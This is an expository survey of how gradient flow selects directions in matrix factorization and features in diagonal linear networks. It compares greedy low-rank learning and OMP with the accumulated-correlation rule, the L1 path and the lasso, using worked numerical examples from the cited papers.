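Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proposed an explicit algorithm that gradient flow imitates, called Greedy Low-Rank Learning (GLRL). Their main setting is $W = UU^\top$ with a convex loss $f(W)$, so $W$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. With $G = -\nabla f(W)$ denoting the negative gradient, GLRL runs as follows.

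1. Start with $W = 0$ and no columns in $U$.
2. Compute $G$ at the current $W$. Stop if it has no positive eigenvalue.
3. Take the unit eigenvector $u$ of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, and add $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,u$ to $U$ as a new column, with $\varepsilon$ tiny.
4. Train all the columns by gradient descent until they converge, then return to step 2.

The residual correlation of a rank-one matrix $uu^\top$ is $\langle uu^\top, G\rangle = u^\top G u$, and the top eigenvector of $G$ maximizes it. Step 3 is therefore OMP's selection rule, applied to a continuum of features and restricted to positive coefficients. Step 4 allows more freedom than OMP's refit, because the columns already in use can rotate as well as change length. An older algorithm, rank-one matrix pursuit, is closer to OMP because it keeps the selected rank-one matrices fixed and refits only their coefficients.

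Gradient flow carries out the selection without computing any eigenvectors. With the loss scaled by one half, the weights follow

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = G\,U .$$

While $U$ is tiny, $G$ stays close to its value at zero. After time $t$, the part of $U$ along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ has been multiplied by about $e^{\mu_i t}$, so the part along the top eigenvector soon becomes much larger than the rest. Li, Luo and Lyu compare this to power iteration, a standard way to find a top eigenvector by repeated multiplication. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then when the top part reaches size 1, the next largest is only about $\varepsilon^{1 - \mu_2/\mu_1}$. With $\mu_2/\mu_1 = 0.8$, its size is about 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 0.01 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

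The theorem for the first phase requires a unique, positive top eigenvalue and initial weights with some component along its eigenvector. Under these conditions, as the initialization scale goes to zero, gradient flow follows the same path as GLRL with one column, after a waiting time that grows without limit. If that path ends at an exact fit, training also ends at an exact fit.

Later phases need more conditions. At each saddle, the current $W$ must be a local minimum among matrices of its rank, and the top eigenvalue of the new $G$ must be unique. The small weights left over must also have positive alignment, which means that the share of them along the new top direction does not shrink to zero as the initialization scale does. Under these conditions, training leaves the saddle along the path GLRL would take. The equivalence over the whole of training is conditional because they treat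 positive alignment as a property of generic problems and do not prove that training always has it.

The first-phase theorem alone was enough to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture. Their counterexample asks for a symmetric completion of

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & R \\ ? & ? & R & ? \\ 1 & R & ? & ? \\ R & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

with $R$ large, say 100. By symmetry, the first phase trains a matrix $vv^\top$ with $v = (a, b, a, b)$. The observed entries require $a^2 = 1$ and $ab = R$, so training reaches $v = (1, R, 1, R)$, an exact fit of rank one with nuclear norm $2R^2 + 2$, or 20,002. Putting $R$ in the diagonal positions and 1 in the other gaps also fits exactly. That matrix has rank two and nuclear norm $4R$, or only 400.

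Li, Luo and Lyu also ran gradient descent on matrix completion problems and found that its path approached GLRL's as the initial weights shrank. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) confirms part of this picture for a fully observed matrix. It proves that training from general small weights stays close to the best rank-$k$ approximation throughout a known interval, for each $k$ in turn. The proof needs no assumption about arrival at saddles because the gradient flow equation has an explicit solution. For deep linear networks, Jacot and colleagues described the jumps between saddles but, as *InRank* (2023) notes, proved only the rank-one step.

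Li, Luo and Lyu found that agreement with GLRL depends much less on the initialization scale at depth 3 and above than at depth 2. The singular-value equation shows why. Suppose two directions have residual correlations 1.1 and 1, both singular values start at $10^{-6}$, and the gradient stays constant until the larger one reaches 1. The smaller one is then about 0.28 at depth 2 and 0.001 at depth 3, so the depth-3 matrix is nearly rank one when the depth-2 model is already learning both directions. Kwon and colleagues used the same one-at-a-time growth to shrink the middle layers of deep linear networks, which made training more than twice as efficient without losing accuracy.

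### Why the matrix model can forget earlier growth

GLRL selects each direction using only the current residual. An informal argument from $dU/dt = GU$ explains why ordinary training should make the same choice, although Li, Luo and Lyu do not explain it in these terms.

If every sensing matrix is diagonal, the matrices commute and $G$ stays diagonal during training. Training then only rescales each row of $U$. At any time, row $i$ is its initial value times $e^{S_i}$, where the accumulated correlation $S_i$ is the integral of $G_{ii}$ over training time so far. The diagonal entries of $W$ therefore behave exactly like the coefficients of a depth-2 diagonal network, including their dependence on earlier phases. The same holds for any commuting sensing matrices in their shared eigenbasis.

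With generic measurements, fitting one direction changes the eigenvectors of $G$ as well as its eigenvalues. Leftover weight that grew along an old eigenvector then has a component along every new one, so growth along one direction carries over to the others.

A small example shows how this changes the selection. Three directions have residual correlations 10, 8 and 2, and fitting the first changes the other two to 1 and 3. All the weights start at size $\varepsilon$. When the first weight has grown from $\varepsilon$ to 1, the second has covered 80% of that distance on a logarithmic scale, and the third 20%.

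- *Without mixing*, the second direction has 20% left to climb at speed 1 and the third has 80% left at speed 3. The second emerges first, although its residual correlation is now only a third as large.
- *With mixing*, weight from the second direction spills into the third, which then has only about 20% left to climb as well. At speed 3 it emerges first, as GLRL would have it.

Even a slight spill is enough when $\varepsilon$ is small. If only one part in 100 crosses over, the third direction starts the new phase 100 times smaller than the second. That ratio is fixed, while the advantage of faster growth increases as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the third direction is learned first once $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-5}$. With larger initial weights, a matrix model whose measurements nearly commute could still select directions by accumulated correlation. In the theorem, the positive alignment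 condition rules this out. The condition holds when mixing gives the new top direction its share of the leftover, but it can fail when the directions stay separate.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) comes closest to this account. It approximates the training of two-layer networks by alternating between two steps. First, dormant neurons, whose weights are still tiny, turn towards the current residual. Then the active neurons minimize the loss together. In a diagonal network, a dormant neuron can change its sign but not its feature. In a fully connected linear network, dormant directions realign with the top singular vectors of the new gradient. In the limit of vanishing initialization, this realignment is instantaneous on the time scale of the jumps, and the procedure reduces to GLRL.

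Earlier training still affects when the next direction emerges. In the approximation of Kunin and colleagues, each dormant direction activates when its accumulated total reaches 1, and realignment does not reset that total. The wait after a jump is therefore $(1 - S)/\sigma$, where $S$ is the total already accumulated and $\sigma$ is the top singular value of the new gradient. In the example with mixing, this is $(1 - 0.8)/3$, or about 0.07, compared with 0.33 from a fresh start. When the covariances commute, the formula gives the same jump times as Gidel and colleagues. For other data it matched simulations well, but Kunin and colleagues leave it as a conjecture because they could not prove how the singular vectors of successive gradients relate.

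### When observations do not connect

In matrix completion, the pattern of observed entries can also keep directions separate. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) treat each row and column as a node and each observed entry as an edge between its row and column. They call the observations connected if this graph is connected. They trained $W = AB$ from small random weights on every pattern of observations in a 3 × 3 matrix. The model found a lowest-rank completion if and only if the pattern was connected.

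One disconnected case fails in an instructive way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & 3 \\ ? & 5 & ? \\ 3 & ? & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four corners share no row or column with the 5, so training splits into two independent systems. The model first fits the corners with a rank-one matrix, then fits the 5 and ends with rank two, although rank-one completions exist. GLRL also ends with rank two, but it fills the missing entries with zeros, while the trained model fills them with values that depend on the random seed. The equivalence fails because it requires the first phase to end at a local minimum among rank-one matrices. That phase ends at $W = vv^\top$ with $v = (1, 0, 3)$, where changing the 0 to a small number would reduce the error on the 5 and keep the rank at one.

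In this example, every symmetric completion without negative eigenvalues has nuclear norm 15, the sum of its diagonal entries, whether its rank is one or two. Bai and colleagues prove that if training converges to an exact fit, it minimizes the nuclear norm when every connected piece is fully observed, as it is here. If some entries within the pieces are unobserved, the model may minimize neither rank nor nuclear norm.

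One extra observation can change whether the trained model minimizes nuclear norm or rank. When Bai and colleagues revealed the entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the upper-left block and a 5 in the lower-right corner, the model had the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. When they also revealed a 6 in the lower-left corner, which connected the two groups of observations, it had the lowest rank but not the smallest nuclear norm. Their rule applies to separate factors $A$ and $B$. In the counterexample of Li, Luo and Lyu, row $i$ and column $i$ share the same weights, so the observations are linked even though the graph of rows and columns has two pieces.

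For connected observations, Bai and colleagues found that the greedy description held closely in a 4 × 4 problem with one entry missing. The completed matrix has rank three if that entry is 1.2 and rank four otherwise. They varied the variance of the initial weights from 1 to $10^{-16}$. Large initial weights almost always led to rank four, and the fourth singular value shrank towards zero as the scale fell. At the smallest scale, the loss fell in steps, and the matrix at each plateau was very close to the best fit of its rank. They could not prove that connected observations guarantee this. They proved that the final rank is as low as possible under the assumption that training reaches the best fit at each rank.

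### Many directions at once

These experiments use small matrices, where the jumps are easy to tell apart. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analysed gradient flow when the input, hidden and output dimensions all grow in proportion, so the number of directions to learn also grows. The first layer starts as a random matrix with orthogonal columns, scaled so that the squared weights are proportional to a small number $\rho$, and the second layer starts at zero.

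Training has two stages. In the first, whose length does not depend on $\rho$, the network's singular vectors turn towards those of the target while the singular values and the loss barely change. The singular values and the loss change noticeably only in the second stage, at times proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. At time $s \log(1/\rho)$, the network has recovered the target's singular values above $1/(2s)$, or as many of them as its width allows. For example, it has recovered those above 2 at $s = 0.25$ and those above 1 at $s = 0.5$. Simulations with 500 input dimensions followed the predicted curves.

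The network still learns the strongest directions first, but the loss falls smoothly instead of in steps, because the target has so many closely spaced singular values that the threshold moves through them continuously. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against greedy learning of rank in a large network. However, the analysis cannot distinguish greedy selection from accumulated correlation, because it assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance). With such inputs, both rules select the directions in the same order, as in the solvable model of Gissin and colleagues.

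## The case for an L1 path: features enter when their accumulated correlation reaches a threshold

Diagonal networks lack the mixing that erases the effects of earlier growth in matrix models, so they select features by a different rule from OMP's. The rule follows from a short calculation, and for two-layer networks a nearly complete theory describes the whole training path.

### Deriving the rule

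In the shared-weight network, gradient flow moves each weight at speed $N w_i^{N-1} u_i$. Measuring time in units that absorb the factor $N$ leaves

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i^{N-1} u_i .$$

The speed depends on both the weight and the residual correlation, but a change of variable separates the two. At depth 2, $\log w_i$ changes at rate $u_i$. At depth 3 and above, $w_i^{-(N-2)}$ changes at rate $-(N-2)u_i$. With the accumulated correlation $S_i(t) = \int_0^t u_i\,dt'$, integrating gives

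$$\log w_i(t) = \log w_i(0) + S_i(t) \quad (N=2),$$
$$w_i(t)^{-(N-2)} = w_i(0)^{-(N-2)} - (N-2)\,S_i(t) \quad (N \ge 3).$$

Past correlations affect the weight only through their total, $S_i$, so a brief strong correlation can have the same effect as a long weak one, and negative correlation cancels an equal amount of positive correlation. A weight that starts at $w_0$ reaches 1 when $S_i$ equals $\ln(1/w_0)$ at depth 2, or $(w_0^{-(N-2)} - 1)/(N-2)$ at depth $N > 2$. If all weights start at the same size, every feature has the same threshold, and the feature whose $S_i$ reaches it first enters first. This holds however the features overlap, because other features affect $w_i$ only by changing $u_i$.

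The network's depth determines how clearly a feature's coefficient reflects its accumulated correlation. The table shows a coefficient that starts at $10^{-6}$, at several stages as the feature's accumulated correlation grows toward the threshold.

| Share of the threshold reached | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.000008 | 0.000004 |
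| 90% | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At depth 4, a feature that is 90% of the way to entering still has a coefficient of only 0.0001, so looking at the coefficients would not distinguish it from a feature that had barely begun to grow.

In the two-sign form, $w_{-,i}$ follows the same equation with $-u_i$ in place of $u_i$, so a negative coefficient emerges when $S_i$ reaches minus the threshold. With every weight starting at $\alpha$, the formula that Bartolomaeus and Rauhut give for the coefficient at depth 3 and above becomes

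$$\beta_i = \alpha^N \left[ (1 - z_i)^{-\frac{N}{N-2}} - (1 + z_i)^{-\frac{N}{N-2}} \right], \qquad z_i = (N-2)\,\alpha^{N-2} S_i ,$$

and at depth 2 it is $\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(2S_i)$. When $\alpha$ is small, the coefficient is negligible unless $z_i$ is close to 1 or −1, where the formula diverges.

The formula also explains why the network refits the features already in use. For each of these features, $S_i$ must stay close to the threshold, because the coefficient would be negligible if $S_i$ were well below it and enormous if $S_i$ were well above it. $S_i$ is therefore almost constant, so the feature's residual correlation must be close to zero. When this holds for every feature in use, their coefficients are the least-squares fit. The network thus refits much as OMP does, but it selects features by $S_i$ instead of $u_i$.

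### Why training ends at the smallest L1 norm

At every depth, $S_i$ is an increasing function of $\beta_i$, the inverse of the formula above. Training moves this function of the coefficient, not the coefficient itself, at a speed equal to the residual correlation. Optimization researchers call such a process a mirror flow. Integrating the function gives a convex penalty $Q_\alpha$ whose slope in each coefficient is proportional to $S_i$. At depth 2 it is

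$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \sum_i \left[ \beta_i \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) - \sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4} + 2\alpha^2 \right],$$

with slope $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2) = 2S_i$.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that if training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. The argument is short. The vector of accumulated correlations is $S = X^\top \nu$, where $\nu$ is the integral of the residual over training. If $\beta$ is the endpoint and $\beta'$ is any other exact fit, convexity gives

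$$Q_\alpha(\beta') \ge Q_\alpha(\beta) + 2\,\nu^\top X(\beta' - \beta) = Q_\alpha(\beta),$$

because $X\beta' = X\beta = y$.

When $\alpha$ is small, the slope of $Q_\alpha$ at a positive coefficient is approximately $\ln(1/\alpha^2) + \ln\beta_i$. The first term is the same for every feature and grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks, while the second stays fixed. If we divide $Q_\alpha$ by $\ln(1/\alpha^2)$, its slopes therefore approach 1 at every positive coefficient and $-1$ at every negative one. These are the slopes of the L1 norm, so the endpoint approaches the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm.

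At depth 2, the approach to the L1 limit is slow. With $\alpha^2 = 10^{-4}$, the slope is 9.2 at a coefficient of 1 and 6.9 at a coefficient of 0.1, a difference of 25%. At depth 3 with $\alpha^3 = 10^{-4}$, the two slopes differ by less than 6%, and a depth-2 network would need $\alpha^2$ of about $10^{-18}$ to match that. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the limit is the same at every depth of 2 or more. Their bounds require an exponentially small initialization scale at depth 2, but only a polynomially small one at greater depths.

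The L1 endpoint matters in practice when the true coefficients are sparse. Woodworth and colleagues considered Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on $r$ of $d$ features. The solution with the smallest L1 norm predicts well from roughly $r \log d$ examples, while the solution reached from large initial weights needs a number proportional to $d$. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) shows that deep diagonal networks favour sparse solutions when the data matrix has the null space property.

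But many paths lead to the same endpoint, so the L1 limit alone does not determine the order in which features enter.

### The jumps between saddles

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion worked out the order for depth 2. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the threshold grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and so does the time needed to reach it. They divided training time by $\ln(1/\alpha)$ to obtain a meaningful limit. With a suitable choice of units, the thresholds become 1 and −1, and three conditions hold at all times:

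- $S_i$ lies between −1 and 1.
- If $S_i$ is strictly between −1 and 1, the coefficient is zero.
- A positive coefficient requires $S_i = 1$, and a negative one requires $S_i = -1$.

Together, these conditions mean that $S$ is a subgradient of the L1 norm at the current coefficients. A subgradient generalizes the slope to functions with corners. The conditions also determine the whole path, which the following algorithm computes.

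1. Set every coefficient and every $S_i$ to zero.
2. Compute the residual correlations. Until the next jump, each $S_i$ changes at the constant speed $u_i$.
3. Find the first time at which some $S_i$ newly reaches 1 or −1, and update all the accumulated correlations to that time.
4. Refit by least squares. Features with $S_i = 1$ may have only positive or zero coefficients, features with $S_i = -1$ only negative or zero ones, and all others stay at zero.
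5. Return to step 2, unless every residual correlation is zero.

The sign constraints in step 4 come from the waiting times. A positive coefficient can become negative only after $S_i$ has fallen from 1 to −1, which takes much longer than the refit, since the refit is instantaneous in rescaled time. So if an ordinary least-squares fit would change a coefficient's sign, the coefficient stops at zero instead, and the feature drops out.

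One of their examples, in which the best fit is (−0.2, 2), includes such a dropout. If the two features have squared lengths 1 and 0.1 and inner product 0.2, their initial residual correlations are 0.2 and 0.16. At time 5 the accumulated correlations are 1 and 0.8, and feature 1 enters with coefficient 0.2. This lowers the residual correlation of feature 2 to 0.12, so feature 2 enters at about time 6.7. The best fit would now give feature 1 a coefficient of −0.2, but its accumulated correlation is still 1, so it drops out and the coefficients become (0, 1.6). The residual correlation of feature 1 is now −0.12. After another 16.7 units of time its accumulated correlation reaches −1, and it returns with its final coefficient of −0.2. OMP, whose refit has no sign constraints, would reach (−0.2, 2) in two steps.

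Pesme and Flammarion proved that the coefficients follow this path in the limit, except at the instants of the jumps. The proof requires the features to be in general position, which holds with probability 1 when the data come from a continuous distribution, but it does not restrict the number of examples or how strongly the features overlap. The loss falls at every jump, and the last point is the solution with the smallest L1 norm. For small but nonzero $\alpha$, the theorem also gives an estimated training time of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times the rescaled time of the last jump.

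When the features are nearly orthogonal in small groups and the $r$ true coefficients are clearly separated in size, the algorithm takes exactly $r$ steps, and the feature with true coefficient $\beta_i^*$ enters at about time $1/|\beta_i^*|$. Features therefore enter in order of decreasing coefficient magnitude. Gissin and colleagues derived the same order for uncorrelated features, and OMP also produces it.

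The theorem also implies that gradient flow can leave a saddle along a direction other than the one where the loss curves downwards most steeply, contrary to a common picture of training. In a diagonal network, the steepest direction belongs to the feature with the largest residual correlation. That feature's weight grows fastest, but it may be far smaller than another feature's when training arrives at the saddle, so the other feature can enter first. Pesme and Flammarion point out that an algorithm that always followed the steepest direction would reproduce OMP, which does not always end at the smallest L1 norm.

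### The same algorithm in compressed sensing

After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that Burger, Möller and colleagues had already published the algorithm in *An adaptive inverse scale space method for compressed sensing* (2013), as a way to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Burger and colleagues started from Bregman iteration, an existing method for L1 problems that repeatedly solves a penalized regression and carries a subgradient forward from one round to the next. As the steps become infinitely small, the subgradient changes at a rate equal to the residual correlations, so it is the accumulated correlation. They realized that the solution is constant except at a finite number of jumps, which makes it possible to compute the path exactly.

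They compared their method with OMP in detail. Both methods start with the same feature. After that, they differ in three ways:

- OMP does not constrain signs when it refits.
- OMP adds exactly one feature per step and never removes any, while the other method can add or remove several at once.
- OMP selects by the current residual correlations. The other method adds these to a running total that, as Burger and colleagues put it, "encodes some history".

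They expected the last difference to matter most.

One of their simulations shows how much the support can change. It used 50 measurements and 1,000 features, 5 of which made up the true signal. The method added one feature in each of the first seven steps. The first three were true features, but the next two were false. With one true feature still missing, the model contained three false ones. All three dropped out as soon as the last true feature entered.

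Moeller and Zhang, in *Fast Sparse Reconstruction*, combined the two methods by keeping the accumulated-correlation rule for selecting features but replacing the sign-constrained refit with ordinary least squares. The resulting greedy algorithm approximates L1 minimization more closely than OMP does, and checking certain signs at the end shows whether it has found the smallest L1 norm. Changing the selection rule is therefore enough to move a greedy method towards the L1 solution, even if features can no longer drop out. But without the sign constraint, the method is no longer guaranteed in general to reach that solution.

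### The lasso path as a time average

The algorithm also resembles LARS, but it does not produce the lasso path that LARS follows. LARS changes the coefficients continuously, whereas the network's coefficients jump. LARS can also start from any point on the lasso path, because the current solution determines its next step. The network's next step depends on $S$, which cannot be recovered from the current coefficients.

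The two become easier to compare when the lasso penalty is written as $\lambda = 1/t$. Let $\hat\beta_t$ be the lasso solution and $\beta_t$ the network's coefficients at rescaled time $t$. Their defining conditions are

$$t\,X^\top(y - X\hat\beta_t) \in \partial\|\hat\beta_t\|_1, \qquad \int_0^t X^\top(y - X\beta_s)\,ds \in \partial\|\beta_t\|_1 ,$$

where $\partial\|\cdot\|_1$ is the set of subgradients. The lasso condition multiplies the current residual correlations by $t$, while the network condition adds up past ones. Now let $\bar\beta_t$ be the average of the network's coefficients from the start of training to time $t$. Since residuals are linear in the coefficients, the integral equals $t\,X^\top(y - X\bar\beta_t)$. The average therefore satisfies the lasso condition whenever $S$ is also a subgradient at $\bar\beta_t$. This holds if features enter and stay. It fails if a feature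 drops out and its $S_i$ moves away from the threshold, because the average still gives that feature a nonzero coefficient.

*Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) shows that differentiating $t\hat\beta_t$ with respect to $t$ removes the shrinkage from the lasso solution. For a single feature of length 1 with correlation $y > 0$, the lasso and the inverse scale space method both bring the feature in at time $1/y$. The lasso then gives it the coefficient $y - 1/t$, which approaches $y$ gradually. The inverse scale space method sets the coefficient to $y$ immediately, and the average of that coefficient from time 0 to $t$ equals the lasso's $y - 1/t$.

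In the earlier example with three orthogonal features and target (3, −2, 1), the network's features enter at times 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Just before the third enters, the network's coefficients are (3, −2, 0), the same as OMP's with two features. Their time average since the start is (2, −1, 0), the same as the lasso solution at $\lambda = 1$. So the network's current coefficients look like the output of a greedy algorithm even when its selection order comes from an L1 rule. The fitted values after each jump are therefore poor evidence of which rule the network follows.

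Berthier proved the connection in two stages. The first, *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022), covered nonnegative coefficients. Under its restrictions on the correlations, the coefficients only rise, so no feature drops out, and their running average converges to the path of the nonnegative lasso. In a simulation with four features, the last one to enter reduced the loss the most and ended with the second-largest coefficient, so features need not enter in order of their final coefficient size or their effect on the loss.

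The second paper (Berthier, 2025, revised March 2026) removes the restrictions on signs and correlations. Let $x(\mu)$ be the lasso solution with penalty $1/\mu$. If each component of $\mu x(\mu)$ moves in only one direction as $\mu$ increases, the running average minimizes the lasso objective exactly in the limit of vanishing initialization. This condition allows lasso coefficients to shrink, as long as they shrink proportionally more slowly than $\mu$ grows. The two-feature example violates it because the feature 1 component of $\mu x(\mu)$ rises until feature 2 enters, then falls.

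When the condition holds and the lasso solution is unique, features enter the network in the same order as in the lasso. This is because the average is the lasso solution, and a feature's average becomes nonzero when the feature first enters the network. In the example with features A, B and C, the network therefore selects B second, as the lasso does, while OMP selects C.

Without the condition, Berthier proved only an approximate version. The error bound depends on how far $\mu x(\mu)$ has moved in the wrong direction, and it shrinks again as training continues. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems he generated, each with four features and three examples. The averaged coefficients came within 4% of the best lasso objective in all 1,000, and the gap was about ten times smaller when the condition held. His plotted examples used an initial scale of $10^{-5}$. The 76% figure probably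 does not carry over to problems with hundreds of features, where some component is more likely to reverse.

His result also explains the earlier observation that training time divided by $\log(1/\text{scale})$ behaves like an inverse lasso penalty, even though the training path differs from the lasso path. Berthier attributes the difference to comparing the lasso with the current coefficients instead of their average. The theorem also covers weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights. If its strength is $\lambda$, the total lasso penalty at rescaled time $s$ is $\lambda + 1/s$, so the implicit part, $1/s$, shrinks during training while the explicit part, $\lambda$, remains.

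### Unequal starting weights

The rule so far assumes that every feature has the same threshold. Real networks usually start from random weights, and the layers of a diagonal network can then begin with different values for the same feature. In Zhao and colleagues' distance-over-speed argument, these differences give each feature its own distance to travel before it emerges.

Take a depth-3 network with coefficient $abc$. While the coefficient is small, its weights change at rates proportional to $bc$, $ac$ and $ab$, so the differences $a^2 - c^2$ and $b^2 - c^2$ stay constant. The three weights can therefore move only along a fixed curve, and the position of $c$ determines the other two. If the weights start at $(a_0, b_0, c_0)$ times a small scale $s$, with $c_0$ the smallest in size and $a_0b_0$ positive, the distance to a large positive coefficient is

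$$D^+ = \int_{c_0}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{\sqrt{x^2 + a_0^2 - c_0^2}\,\sqrt{x^2 + b_0^2 - c_0^2}} ,$$

and the distance $D^-$ to a large negative one is the same integral from $-\infty$ to $c_0$. With a constant residual correlation $u$, the feature takes about $D^+/(s\,|u|)$ to emerge if $u$ is positive. For starting weights in the proportions 1, 1 and 0.5, $D^+$ is about 1.21 and $D^-$ about 2.42. Such a feature needs twice as much accumulated correlation to enter with a negative coefficient as with a positive one.

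After each jump, the refit takes so little time that the unused weights barely move. They resume from the positions they had reached, and the correlations of the new residual become their speeds. The process is therefore the algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion with a separate pair of thresholds for each feature. Zhao and colleagues proved that it ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

$$R(\beta) = \sum_i \left( D_i^+ \beta_i^+ + D_i^- \beta_i^- \right),$$

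where $\beta_i^+$ and $\beta_i^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of $\beta_i$. This is a weighted L1 norm, and it penalizes a feature more if its initial weights put it further from its threshold.

The weights in this norm can change which features the network selects without changing how many it selects. Zhao and colleagues give a problem with four features and two examples where the ordinary L1 norm selects features 3 and 4, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the penalty on feature 1 selects features 1 and 4 instead, with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71.

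This dependence on the relative sizes of the initial weights persists at depth 3 as the scale goes to zero, whereas Woodworth and colleagues found that it disappears at depth 2. At depth 2, doubling a feature's starting weight subtracts $\ln 2$ from a threshold of $\ln(1/w_0)$, which is a negligible change once the threshold is large. At depth 3, doubling the weight halves the threshold, however small the scale. A deep diagonal network with random initial weights can therefore select features in a different order from the plain lasso, even in the limit. A comparison between such a network and either OMP or the lasso should give all features the same starting weights, or the results will partly reflect the initialization.

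### Vanishing initialization and gradient flow

The exact results about selection order hold only in the limit as the initial weights go to zero. Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on two-layer models with an initialization scale of $10^{-60}$, which required high-precision software. The coefficients after each jump closely matched the predictions, but nobody trains ordinary networks from such small weights.

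With larger initial weights, features whose accumulated correlations are close together grow at the same time, and the correlations that build up during a refit are no longer negligible. Pesme and Flammarion did not prove a rate of convergence, and in their experiments the agreement with the limit worsened quickly after each saddle. The theory is therefore most reliable for the first few features to enter. Later features are harder to predict at realistic initialization scales, even when the limiting order is known exactly.

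The proofs about selection order also assume gradient flow, and Zhao and colleagues saw one effect of finite steps in an experiment. Under gradient flow, a coefficient's weights must return to their original tiny scale before the coefficient can change sign. In the experiment, a coefficient changed sign without this happening, and its accumulated correlation then no longer determined exactly how much further the coefficient had to grow.

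## Where OMP and the network choose different features

OMP and a diagonal network with equal starting weights choose the same first feature. After that they can choose different features, because OMP compares current residual correlations $u_i$ and the network compares accumulated correlations $S_i$. The examples below use the limit as the initialization goes to zero and scale time so that the thresholds are 1 and −1.

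### An example with three features

Suppose three features each have length 1. Features 1 and 2 have inner product 0.6, features 1 and 3 have inner product −0.1, and features 2 and 3 are orthogonal. Their correlations with the target are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, and together they can fit the target exactly.

Both methods start with feature 1 and give it the coefficient 1. This lowers the residual correlation of feature 2 to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and raises that of feature 3 to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. In the network, feature 1 enters at time 1, when features 2 and 3 have accumulated 0.9 and 0.3.

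| After feature 1 enters | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Accumulated correlation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Accumulated correlation still needed | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Waiting time in the network | 0.33 | 1.75 |

OMP adds feature 3 because 0.4 is larger than 0.3. The network adds feature 2, which needs only 0.1 more. After each has selected two features, OMP has the coefficients (1.04, 0, 0.40) and the network has (0.72, 0.47, 0). Both then add the remaining feature and end at (0.78, 0.43, 0.38). OMP therefore selects the features in the order 1, 3, 2, and the network selects them in the order 1, 2, 3.

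The network adds feature 2 before feature 3, which is not the greedy choice even if the other coefficients can adjust. After refitting, feature 3 lowers the squared error by 0.162 and feature 2 by 0.141, so forward stepwise selection would choose feature 3, as OMP does. The lasso adds the two features in the same order as the network, feature 2 at a penalty of 0.75 and feature 3 at 0.35. These penalties are the reciprocals of the network's entry times, 1.33 and 2.86.

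Most of feature 2's accumulated correlation came from a part of the target that feature 1 now fits. OMP disregards that part once feature 1 is in the model, but the network's weights for feature 2 have already grown and keep that growth. Feature 3 could overtake feature 2 only if its residual correlation were more than seven times feature 2's. The network therefore tends to add features earlier than OMP does when they overlap with features already in use. At depth 2, though, the first two features would be hard to tell apart in a real training run. Feature 2 is so close to its threshold when feature 1 enters that the two grow almost together unless the initial weights are extremely small.

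### Features that drop out

The final supports can differ too, because the network can remove features and OMP cannot. In the two-feature example from *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, feature 1 enters, drops out and returns with the opposite sign. Both methods still end with both features, because the only exact fit uses both. (The paper prints the squared length of feature 2 as −0.2, which is impossible, but its other numbers imply 0.1.) But when there are more features than examples, a feature that drops out may never return.

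Zhao and colleagues work through such a case with two examples and four features. The target is (1, 0). Feature 1 is (1, 0.5), feature 2 is (0.5, 1), feature 3 is (0.7, 0.1) and feature 4 is (0, 0.7).

The initial correlations are 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, so OMP selects feature 1 first, with coefficient 0.8. The other three features then have correlations of −0.3, 0.1 and −0.28 with the residual. OMP adds feature 2 and reaches an exact fit at (1.33, −0.67, 0, 0).

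In the network, feature 2 has accumulated 0.5, but its residual correlation is now negative, so the total must fall to −1 before the feature enters, which would take 5 units of time. Feature 3's residual correlation is a third as large, but it enters second because it takes only 3 units to rise from 0.7 to 1. The best fit with features 1 and 3 would make feature 1 negative, so feature 1 drops out. Feature 4 then enters, and training ends at (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20).

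The two solutions have no feature in common. Both use two features and fit the data exactly, but the L1 norm is 2.00 for OMP and 1.63 for the network.

### Feature scale

Whether OMP and the network disagree on this problem depends on the lengths of the features. Features 1 and 2 have length 1.12, while features 3 and 4 have lengths of about 0.7. If we scale all four to length 1, feature 3 has the largest initial correlation, and both methods choose feature 3 and then feature 4.

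In the network, doubling a feature's length doubles the rate at which its correlation accumulates. A longer feature also adds less to the L1 norm, because it needs a smaller coefficient to make the same contribution. Moeller and Zhang note that unequal lengths have the same effect as a weighted L1 norm. In the three-feature example, making feature 3 two and a half times as long cuts its waiting time to 0.25, and the network then selects it before feature 2.

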